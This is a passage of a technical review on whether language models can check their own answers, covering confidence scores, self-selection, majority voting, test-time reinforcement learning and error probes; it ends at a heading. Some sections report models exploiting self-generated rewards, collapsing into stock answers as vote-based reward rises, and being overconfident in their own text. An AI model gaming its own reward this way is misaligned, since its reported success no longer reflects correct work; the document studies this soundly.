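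In another experiment, models of each size judged answers from models of other sizes. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify, whatever the size of the judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. This is a mild form of the circularity, because a model tends not to give answers it could easily recognise as wrong. Larger models were still better judges, even of their own answers, and the researchers inferred that checking improves faster than answering as models grow. Later results make this inference hard to accept as a general rule.

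### Confidence in words

A model's stated confidence is convenient but is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared models' stated confidence with the probability they assigned to their chosen option. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence with either one of ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. The AUROC for correctness was between 0.53 and 0.65 for the labels, between 0.51 and 0.68 for the numbers, and between 0.62 and 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option.

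Each model then saw its answer again and had to decide whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The confidence labels predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. This could happen simply because a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Its stated confidence would then predict the decision very well, regardless of how well it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's likelihood could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level.

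A model's stated confidence largely measures its tendency to commit to its answer. High stated confidence and the model's decision to answer are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence that the answer is right.

### P(True) against the cheap baseline

Phalod tested whether the second step in P(True) is worthwhile. The test used five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

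The models did not write their answers. Instead, a program scored each option by the probability of its tokens t₁, …, t_L after the question q:

total = Σ log p(t_j | q, earlier tokens)

average = total / L

The two scores can be highest for different options. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.4, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The short option has the higher total score, because 0.4 is more than 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The long option has the higher average score, because the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.68, which is more than 0.4.

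The model's answer was the option with the highest average. Phalod computed P(True) for that answer and compared it with the answer's share of probability among the options, based on the averages. A second baseline used totals instead, both to choose the answer and to compute its share. The table gives the AUROC of each measure with the default wording of the check.

| Questions | Model | Average likelihood | P(True) | Total likelihood |
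|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
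| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On science questions, P(True) was a large improvement for three of the models. On TruthfulQA, it helped Qwen-7B only a little and worsened results for three others. TinyLlama's 0.363 means a randomly chosen wrong answer had about a 64% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen right one. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the DeepSeek model is slightly larger than Qwen-7B and its P(True) was useless on both sets.

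The difference matters even more when someone wants to use only reliable answers. If at most 10% of accepted answers may be wrong, P(True) let Qwen-7B answer 46% of the science questions, compared with 1% for average likelihood and 33% for total likelihood. On TruthfulQA, P(True) let it answer 0.3% of the questions, compared with 12% for total likelihood. The comparison with total likelihood is imperfect because that baseline ranks a different set of chosen answers, but a builder could also choose answers that way without extra computation.

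### Do misconceptions look right twice?

A plausible explanation for the contrast is that some errors on science questions are slips of reasoning, which a second look may reveal. But a model that has absorbed a misconception from its training text would judge its answer by the same false belief that produced it, so the answer would still look right. Kadavath and colleagues had already noted that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

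Phalod's results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Phalod calls it an interpretation and not a demonstrated mechanism, because the two benchmarks differ in several ways at once. Some of the numbers also fit it badly. P(True) was close to chance for TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model on science questions too, so these models may just be poor judges of anything. With a different wording of the check, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, which would be odd if the cause were a settled false belief. And if Qwen-7B's misconceptions were firmly held, its answer likelihoods ought to fail as well, yet the total likelihood reached 0.742. (The total favours short options, so it may do well for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge.)

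Kadavath and colleagues also found that their largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when choosing among lettered options. A better test of the explanation would be to mark which wrong answers are common misconceptions, then compare the miss rate on those with the rate on other errors from the same benchmark.

### The language of the check

P(True) can also depend on features of the prompt unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (October 2026) separated the effects of the question's language, the language the model had to answer in, and the language of the checking instruction. Ten open-weight models answered questions from three benchmarks in every combination of question and answer language, using six languages. Each model then checked each of its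 answers six times, with the instruction in a different language each time, so any difference between those checks came from the instruction alone.

On average, the language of the instruction changed the expected calibration error by up to 0.04 and the AUROC by no more than 0.02, but some individual scores changed much more. One correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. On the two benchmarks with free-text answers, asking for the answer in the same language as the question or the check raised the AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 but did not improve calibration. If a team sets a threshold with English instructions and the prompt is later translated, the threshold may therefore let through a different share of errors.

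The same study shows why the outside labels need checking too. In a sample of multiple-choice answers, an automated judge marked 66% right, while human reviewers marked 38% right. With the judge's labels, models seemed to do only 3.8 percentage points better on English questions than on Hindi ones. The gap was 19.8 points when Yeom and colleagues compared the chosen option with the answer key instead, though some of it may come from faulty translations.

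### Errors in the model's own text

Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that their models generally could not distinguish their own words from anyone else's. Assistant models differ because markers in the prompt separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this matters by placing the same answer either in the model's reply or in the user's message. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher for six open-weight models when the answer appeared as the model's own. For confidence stated as a percentage, the difference was 18.1 points. GPT-5.2 also showed a difference, of 7.6 points for P(True).

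The experiment placed each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, whether or not the model would have chosen it, so the effect comes from labelling the text as the model's, not from the model having worked out the answer. The effect is easy to reduce by presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking about it, but this corrects only part of the overconfidence. The confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, because exactly one is right. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The medical-image experiments also showed that a verifier can keep favouring its own mistakes when the prompt doesn't attribute them to anyone.

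*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used a similar design to study whether models correct errors. Tsui inserted a wrong answer or a faulty step into the user's message or the beginning of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The easiest errors were statements such as 1 + 1 = 3. One model explained at length that the answer was 2 when this error was in the user's message, but stopped without comment when the same words appeared as its own reply.

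Tsui's measure compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in each case:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Across 14 open models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when the errors are its own instead of the user's, not the share of all errors it missed. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%.

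The design was meant to distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge to recognise an error from one that has the knowledge but doesn't use it. The question and the error are the same whether the error appears in the user's message or in the model's own reply, so a model that corrects the user must have the necessary knowledge. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which is further evidence. "Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so it can only have helped the model use knowledge it already had. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In typical datasets for training assistants, the median reply contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that tend to introduce a correction. Training a Llama model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out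 long working before they answer, showed little or no blind spot.

These results are encouraging, but most of them concern errors that someone else planted. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. These are errors that the models could have caught in their own answers but didn't. The other 90% or so may reflect missing knowledge, which changing the label or adding a word can't supply. Every test item also contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

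### Choosing among eight tries

Competition mathematics gives a cleaner view of errors that models make on their own. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each model tried every problem eight times and then used its own judgement to pick one of its answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems, but picked a right answer on only 41.9%.

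Jain reports that this recovers 36% of the headroom, meaning the possible improvement over some baseline b. The baseline follows from the other figures:

(41.9 − b) / (54.7 − b) = 0.36

41.9 − 0.36 × 54.7 = 0.64 × b

b ≈ 34.7

The baseline of 34.7% is presumably the accuracy of a single try. Perfect selection would have added 20 percentage points, and the model's own judgement added about 7. The model produced a right answer on 47 of the 86 problems and picked one on 36, while a random choice would have been right on about 30. Self-checking therefore helped, but on 11 problems the model picked a wrong answer after producing a right one. The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, achieved 43% of the gain that perfect selection would have given it.

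Jain also had models from other families select the answer. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3, so using a different family was evidently not enough to improve accuracy. But on 86 problems, these differences amount to three more correct selections with the stronger model and two fewer with the weaker one, which is too little to support a general rule about how strong a checker has to be.

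Earlier tests on hard mathematics suggest that how well a model checks a solution depends on which model wrote it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged individual steps of solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. This could be favouritism, or the errors in Gemini's solutions may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors there.

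Jain found a larger gap for the stronger of the two models and concludes that the gap widens with ability, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. *Mind the Gap* (2024) seems to conflict with that conclusion. It measured how much a model gains by filtering its answers through its own checks and found that, with a suitable way of checking, the relative gain rose steadily with the computing power used in training. The two findings are compatible because Jain's gap concerns the right answers that self-checking leaves unused, and a better model can gain more from its checks while still leaving more of those answers unused.

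A deeper disagreement is about why checking an answer should be easier than producing one. For many mathematical puzzles, such as sudoku, checking a solution is provably easier than finding one, or at least widely believed to be. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that this is irrelevant if language models work by approximate retrieval, since they would then retrieve a verdict in much the same way as an answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that training a model to answer better doesn't make it correspondingly better at checking, even on the same task.

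### Training a model to check itself

If checking doesn't improve by itself, it may be possible to train it directly. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, May 2026) trains the checker in a loop where one copy of a model solves a problem, another accepts the solution or explains what is wrong with it, and the first tries again. Without this training, the checker's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat.

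Their method relies on the fact that a model can often find the flaw in a solution when it has a correct solution beside it, even if it can't find the flaw alone. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the problem x, the attempt y and a reference solution y*. Another copy, the student, sees only x and y, and learns to produce the same verdicts and explanations. Training minimises, over many attempts,

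D(student(x, y), teacher(x, y, y*)) + λ · L

Here D measures how far apart the two copies' output probability distributions are. L is a second objective that rewards the student for verdicts that agree with the true answer, and λ sets the weight of L.

On the hardest science problems in the test, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 1.5% without a checker, 2.1% with itself as an untrained checker, and 21.0% with the trained checker. On mathematics problems, at the same acceptance rate, the solutions the trained checker accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning to locate errors.

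This answers the claim that models can't learn to check their own work, but not the worry about circularity, because the method, despite its name, relies on outside information during training. The teacher sees reference solutions, and the true answers determine whether a verdict earns a reward. Once trained, the checker needs neither and can apply what it learned to new problems, but someone still needs outside labels to find out whether it works on problems unlike those in its training.

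Wu and Raghunathan also tried a version without reference solutions, in which the model learned to solve problems while using its own untrained feedback. After twenty rounds of checking and revision, it solved 39.4% of the test problems, compared with 43.3% for the version with the trained checker and 30.4% for a model that had learned without feedback. Each reward during training still depended on whether the final answer matched the true one.

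## Treating the model's agreement with itself as proof

Wu and Raghunathan's checker learned from problems with known answers. When nobody knows the answers, builders usually rely on agreement. They ask a model the same question many times, or train the same network twice, and treat a repeated answer as correct. This makes some sense because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so right answers should repeat more often than careless mistakes, but stable errors repeat too.

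### Majority votes and semantic entropy

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program samples N solutions to a problem, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most frequent one. Despite the name, the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for the method. If each solution is independently right with probability p and N is odd, the chance that more than half of them are right is

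P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than N/2

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions out of N. If p is above 0.5, this chance approaches 1 as N grows.

The winning answer's share of the vote can also serve as a confidence score. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, after training on mathematics problems, the winning answer was right less often as its share of the vote fell, and the decline was almost linear. Agreement is therefore informative on average.

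Counting identical answers works for numbers but not for sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues addressed this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method puts two answers in the same cluster if a language model judges that each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the clusters, a standard measure of spread:

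semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of cluster c, which the share of samples in it can approximate. Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "Rome" twice. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 1.03. As two clusters with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, they have an entropy of 0.50. If all ten samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, whether they are right or wrong.

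Farquhar and colleagues stated this limit explicitly. They aimed to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They excluded systematic failures of reasoning and answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a common misconception. Not every use of such clusters can exclude these errors. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists a training method that rewards each answer by the share of samples in its cluster, so an error repeated in every sample earns the maximum reward.

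### Disagreement between training runs

Another method varies the training instead of the sampling. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and training images, varying only random elements such as the starting weights or the order of the images. They then counted how often the two networks gave different labels to new, unlabelled images.

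In principle, how often two networks disagree could be a poor guide to their accuracy. If each has an error rate of ε, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0, when they make identical errors, to 2ε, when they never err on the same image. On three standard image collections, it was close to ε. When the networks learned from separate data, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate. With shared data it was typically 1 to 1.3 times, so disagreement somewhat understated the errors.

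Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, averaged over training runs, whenever the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble is all the networks that such training could produce, and its confidence in a label is the share of networks that predict it. This confidence must be calibrated for every label, not only the most popular one.

A short proof comes from Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. For a given image, let p_k be the share of networks that choose label k, and q_k the probability that k is the true label. Then

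- two random networks agree with probability Σ p_k · p_k
- one random network is right with probability Σ p_k · q_k

If the ensemble is calibrated, the two sums have the same average over all images, and the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

Suppose that for each image in a group, 80% of the networks choose "cat" and 20% choose "dog". Two networks disagree with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. If 80% of the images show cats and the rest show dogs, the error rate is also 0.32. If only half show cats, the error rate is 0.50, but the disagreement rate is still 0.32. If every network chooses "cat" for pictures of dogs, the disagreement rate is 0 and the error rate is 1.

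The proof makes the result less surprising, because the first sum is the accuracy that the ensemble's own probabilities predict. The disagreement rate is therefore the ensemble's estimate of its own error. The same theorem holds for the output probabilities of a single network. In both cases, if the system is calibrated in this sense, its estimate of its own average error is right.

Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that the method is circular. The gap between error and disagreement can't exceed the ensemble's calibration error, but measuring calibration error on new data requires labels for that data. Anyone with those labels can measure the error rate directly. The alternative is to assume that calibration measured on old data still holds. Kirsch and Gal found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on data like the training data, so the assumption is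 weakest where the estimated error is high and a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues saw a preprint of this criticism and added the circularity as a caveat in the final version of their paper.

Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in a different style from their training images, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks first trained on a large general image collection, disagreement approximately matched error in all but three combinations of styles, but identifying those three required labels.

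### What more samples can and cannot fix

If a vote among a few samples is unreliable, the natural response is to take more samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far this can help. They consider a question with two possible answers, which a model answers m times independently, where m is odd. Let ρ be the probability that a single answer is right. Three quantities describe the vote:

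- B is 1 if the model's most common answer, over unlimited samples, is wrong (ρ below ½), and 0 if it is right.
- V is the probability that the majority of the m samples differs from that most common answer.
- U is the probability that the majority of the m samples is wrong.

When the most common answer is right, the vote goes wrong only if chance produces an unusual sample, so U = V. When the most common answer is wrong, the vote is wrong unless chance produces an unusual sample, so U = 1 − V. One formula covers both cases:

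U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

An unusual sample is one in which the share of right answers falls on the other side of ½ from ρ. That share must therefore miss its expected value by at least |ρ − ½|. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent samples strays, gives

V ≤ exp(−2m · (ρ − ½)²)

The number of samples, m, is in the exponent, so V shrinks exponentially as m grows, but B doesn't depend on m. The table shows the exact probability that the majority is wrong for two models, one that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time.

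| Samples | Right 60% of the time | Right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 33 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

In the second column, taking more samples makes the majority vote less accurate. A single answer has a 40% chance of being right, but the majority of 101 answers has only a 2% chance.

A builder can't tell from the votes which column applies, because 101 samples split about 61 to 40 in both cases. If answer A gets 61 votes and answer B gets 40, A may be correct and the model right 60% of the time, or B may be correct and the model right 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally identify this part of the error without outside supervision.

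Most sets of questions contain both kinds. If 80% are of the first kind and 20% of the second, the majority answer is wrong on 27% of all questions with 33 samples and on 21% with 101. Taking more samples can't bring this below 20%, because the most common answer is wrong on that share of the questions.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote over the model's repeated answers can pick the right one even if the model is right only 40% of the time, because the other 60% may be spread over many wrong answers. The vote fails when a single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

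### Turning the majority into a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning is the vote-based training described earlier, applied to the very questions that the model has to answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark without using the answers. The procedure is:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and their most frequent final answer becomes the target.
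2. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the target and 0 if it doesn't.
3. An update based on 32 of the solutions makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.
4. The updated model writes new solutions, and the vote is repeated.

Step 3 compares each reward r with the other rewards for the same question. The size and direction of the push depend on the "advantage":

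A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the majority answer is wrong. Of 32 solutions, 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are right, and 4 give other wrong answers. Solutions that match the majority get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean reward is 18/32 = 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.50. The 18 solutions that share a wrong answer therefore get an advantage of +0.88, while the 10 right ones get −1.13.

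Despite this, Zuo and colleagues report large gains. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, though it fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. Its learning curve on MATH-500 came close to that of a model trained on the true answers to the same problems. On another competition set, a smaller model's single answers after training were on average more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority vote before training, so it had learned to do more than repeat its original majority answers.

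Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. If its main weakness had been mathematical, the gap between these scores should have been much larger. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, under a limit of 3,072, and 624 afterward. Learning to finish an answer in the required form may explain much of the gain on those problems. He and colleagues cite earlier work that explains early gains in this kind of training similarly.

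Zuo and colleagues explain the gains partly by what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, every other wrong answer still gets the correct reward of 0. The untrained model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all its answers.

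That 92% is only partly reassuring because it includes wrong answers that correctly received zero. Suppose that 5 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer and are rewarded for agreeing, 2 are right but get zero, and 25 give other wrong answers and also get zero. Those 25 zeros make 78% of the rewards correct, even though every rewarded solution is wrong. Shen and colleagues audited a run on MATH-500 in which about 94% of the rewards were correct at the start and end. In the last part of the run, 82% of the incorrect rewards went to wrong answers that should have received zero.

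Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong labels on unrelated questions tend to cancel out explains more, because it concerns the direction of the whole update. In their experiments, training on majority votes and training on true answers gave the same accuracy on the training problems for the first 15 steps. But over the run, the gap between the reward from votes and the true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 with vote training, while it stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10 with true answers as the reward. Vote training was thus putting more weight on wrong majorities before this was visible in the accuracy.

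### How agreement rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues describe the process mathematically. Let p be the probability of the current majority answer, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the current reward, the new probability would be

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is true. If that factor were 2, repeated updates would raise an answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.57, then 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91. A real training step moves the probability in the same direction, but less far. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1.

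For two possible answers, *Co-RL* (2026) proves that accuracy rises if it starts above one half and falls if it starts below. At exactly one half, accuracy stays constant unless a disturbance, however small, moves it away. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the general case as a race between the leading answers. Because the model's own random samples determine the reward, chance affects the result even when the training steps are small.

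He et al. also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident solutions. The model's top answer changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, on only 3 problems. On the other 22, training only increased its confidence in its original top answer.

Training on many questions allows a more drastic failure, because giving every question the same answer also produces perfect agreement. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, accuracy on separate tests rose as quickly as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward from votes shot up. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question.

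*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows that such a failure can occur even when a model works out the correct answer. A 3-billion-parameter model was asked how much sucrose a solution required. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a rotating wheel. All its samples gave the same final answer, so it received the full reward both times.

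Wang and colleagues recorded the clearest case of agreement rising while accuracy fell, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 30 AIME problems of 2025. The majority answers were almost all wrong from the beginning. During training, the average share of samples that agreed with the majority rose towards 1, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was larger on 1,351 university-level mathematics questions, where plain test-time reinforcement learning reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family improved from 72.4% to 76.1% on those questions.

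Average accuracy can also hide losses. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training with three models. Only 0.7% went from unsolvable to solved, while 21.6% were solvable at the start and lost accuracy. Gains on problems the models could already solve offset these losses in the average. The losses varied widely by model, affecting 53.8% of MATH-500 problems for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them reliably. Stronger models may therefore be safer to train this way on familiar material, but this is weak evidence about questions at the edge of their ability.

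Training on a small set can prevent collapse, but it is unclear how generally. In He and colleagues' experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model never collapsed on sets of 128 problems or fewer, but always did on sets of 512 or more. It even improved on separate tests after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. The researchers suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. But a small set is not always enough, since the collapse that Wang and colleagues reported happened with 30 problems.

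He and colleagues use the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with true answers. The longer the model lasts before fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct, the more it gains. They say this measure needs no true answers, but they define a correct reward as one that matches the reward from the true answer, so a builder without labels would need some substitute for the true answers.

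### Remedies with and without outside information

Some remedies use only the votes. Lin and colleagues track how often a question's majority answer changes from step to step. While the answer is unstable, they reduce the reward and give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. If a contested answer later becomes dominant, they skip some of the updates on that question. With these changes, the share of problems on which the Llama model lost accuracy fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the majority answer stops changing whether the model settles on a right answer or a wrong one, so stability can't show whether the answer is correct.

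Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is split. This addresses the sampling part of the error, but they say that a decisive wrong majority may still look reliable. On the university-level questions, their method left the small model at 45.3%, compared with 10.9% after plain vote training. On the 2025 AIME problems, the small model also collapsed under their method.

A little outside information can help without affecting the rewards. Shafayat and colleagues suggest testing the model regularly on a small labelled set to decide when to stop training, and keeping the version with the best score. This can preserve the early gains, but it doesn't help with questions where the majority was wrong from the start.

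Tools can change the target itself. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model translates each solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. In Shen and colleagues' example, doubling the votes of the 10 right solutions would give them 20, enough to beat the 18 wrong ones. But if the check also confirmed three of the wrong solutions, the wrong answer would win by 21 to 20. Running the program catches errors of calculation because the arithmetic is done outside the language model. But the language model still chooses what to compute, so the check can't catch a misread problem if the model carries the same misreading into the program.

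He and colleagues count an even weaker arrangement as an external reward. Their model judged its own solutions to puzzles where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value. Accuracy kept improving, and the rewards recovered after the model had begun to exploit its own checking. This probably worked because such expressions are easy to check, but the model was still checking itself. The reward would have been external if a calculator had done the checking.

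Shen and colleagues use labels more directly. They train a second language model, the corrector, on problems with known answers, giving extra weight to majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are right. They then freeze the corrector and use it on other problems. If it accepts the majority answer, that answer becomes the target. Otherwise, it checks the second most frequent answer, and if it rejects that too, no solution gets a reward.

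| Remedy | Outside information | Result compared with plain vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking unstable majorities (Lin and colleagues) | None | Average accuracy 2.1 to 5.1 points higher on three models |
| Smaller updates on split votes (Wang and colleagues) | None | Matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 settings |
| Stopping early (Shafayat and colleagues) | A small labelled set, used to choose when to stop | Keeps the best accuracy reached |
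| Running code (*Tool Verification*) | The output of programs that a language model wrote | Average accuracy 1.5 to 2.9 points higher on five models |
| Trained corrector (Shen and colleagues) | True answers to other problems | Higher accuracy in all nine configurations |

The experiments used different models and tests, so the rows can't be ranked. Still, the remedies that add outside information don't show obviously larger average gains. A method can avoid much of the damage from vote training by updating more cautiously. Outside information should matter most where the majority is wrong. The results with tools fit this expectation. On MATH-500, the relative improvement over plain vote training was 0.2% on the easiest problems and 4.3% on the hardest.

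The corrector experiments measure the contribution of labels more directly. On solutions from a model trained by plain voting, the corrector accepted 52% of the wrong answers before its own training and 18% afterwards. When Shen and colleagues applied both kinds of reward to the same 92,160 solutions, the corrector reduced incorrect rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. It removed 73% of the rewards for wrong answers but withheld rewards from more of the right ones.

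Labels did not make up for a weak corrector. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, a corrector of the same size closed 12% of the gap between training on votes and training on true answers, while a 4-billion-parameter corrector closed 38.5%. Freezing the corrector keeps the model's later majority answers from becoming the corrector's labels, but a frozen corrector can't learn from new kinds of error, whereas a system retrained on a verifier's rejections might. Rejecting a wrong majority answer also doesn't always lead to the right one. If the corrector keeps rejecting both leading answers, the model gets no reward on that question and may stay wrong.

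## Training an error detector on the model's embeddings

Shen and colleagues used known answers to train a language model as a corrector. The same kind of labels can train a probe, a far smaller model that takes the answering model's hidden states as input instead of its text. Probes can pick up signs of error that never reach the output. Tan and colleagues' probe, for example, detected stable errors much better than the model's agreement with itself did.

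### Fitting a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Put many questions to the model and keep its answers.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference.
3. Run the model over each question and answer, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the marks from the hidden states.
5. Test the classifier on questions that had no part in the fitting.

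Most probes are linear, including the one described earlier that detects errors in mathematical reasoning. The learned weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends only on how far a state lies along it. Researchers call it a truth direction if it separates true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fit such probes to statements given to the model, such as "The city of Paris is in France", but the method is the same for answers the model writes.

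In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and one of the training sets in this study has 1,116 statements. A linear classifier with more weights than training examples can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, so its score on those examples is almost no evidence that it can detect errors in new ones. It has to be tested on examples it wasn't trained on, and that test is easy to get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes several mistakes that affected earlier results. In one case, each source item produced several examples, and a random split put examples from the same item in both the training and test sets. In another, on school mathematics, Kirin had cut off each solution at or before the point where the correct number first appeared, so the amount of text the probe read depended on the label it was supposed to predict.

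The labels can also measure the wrong thing. With a limit of 224 tokens, about 61% of the mathematics answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that a program could parse were correct. Many of the original "errors" were solutions cut off by the token limit, so a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to recognise long solutions.

### What outside labels cannot add

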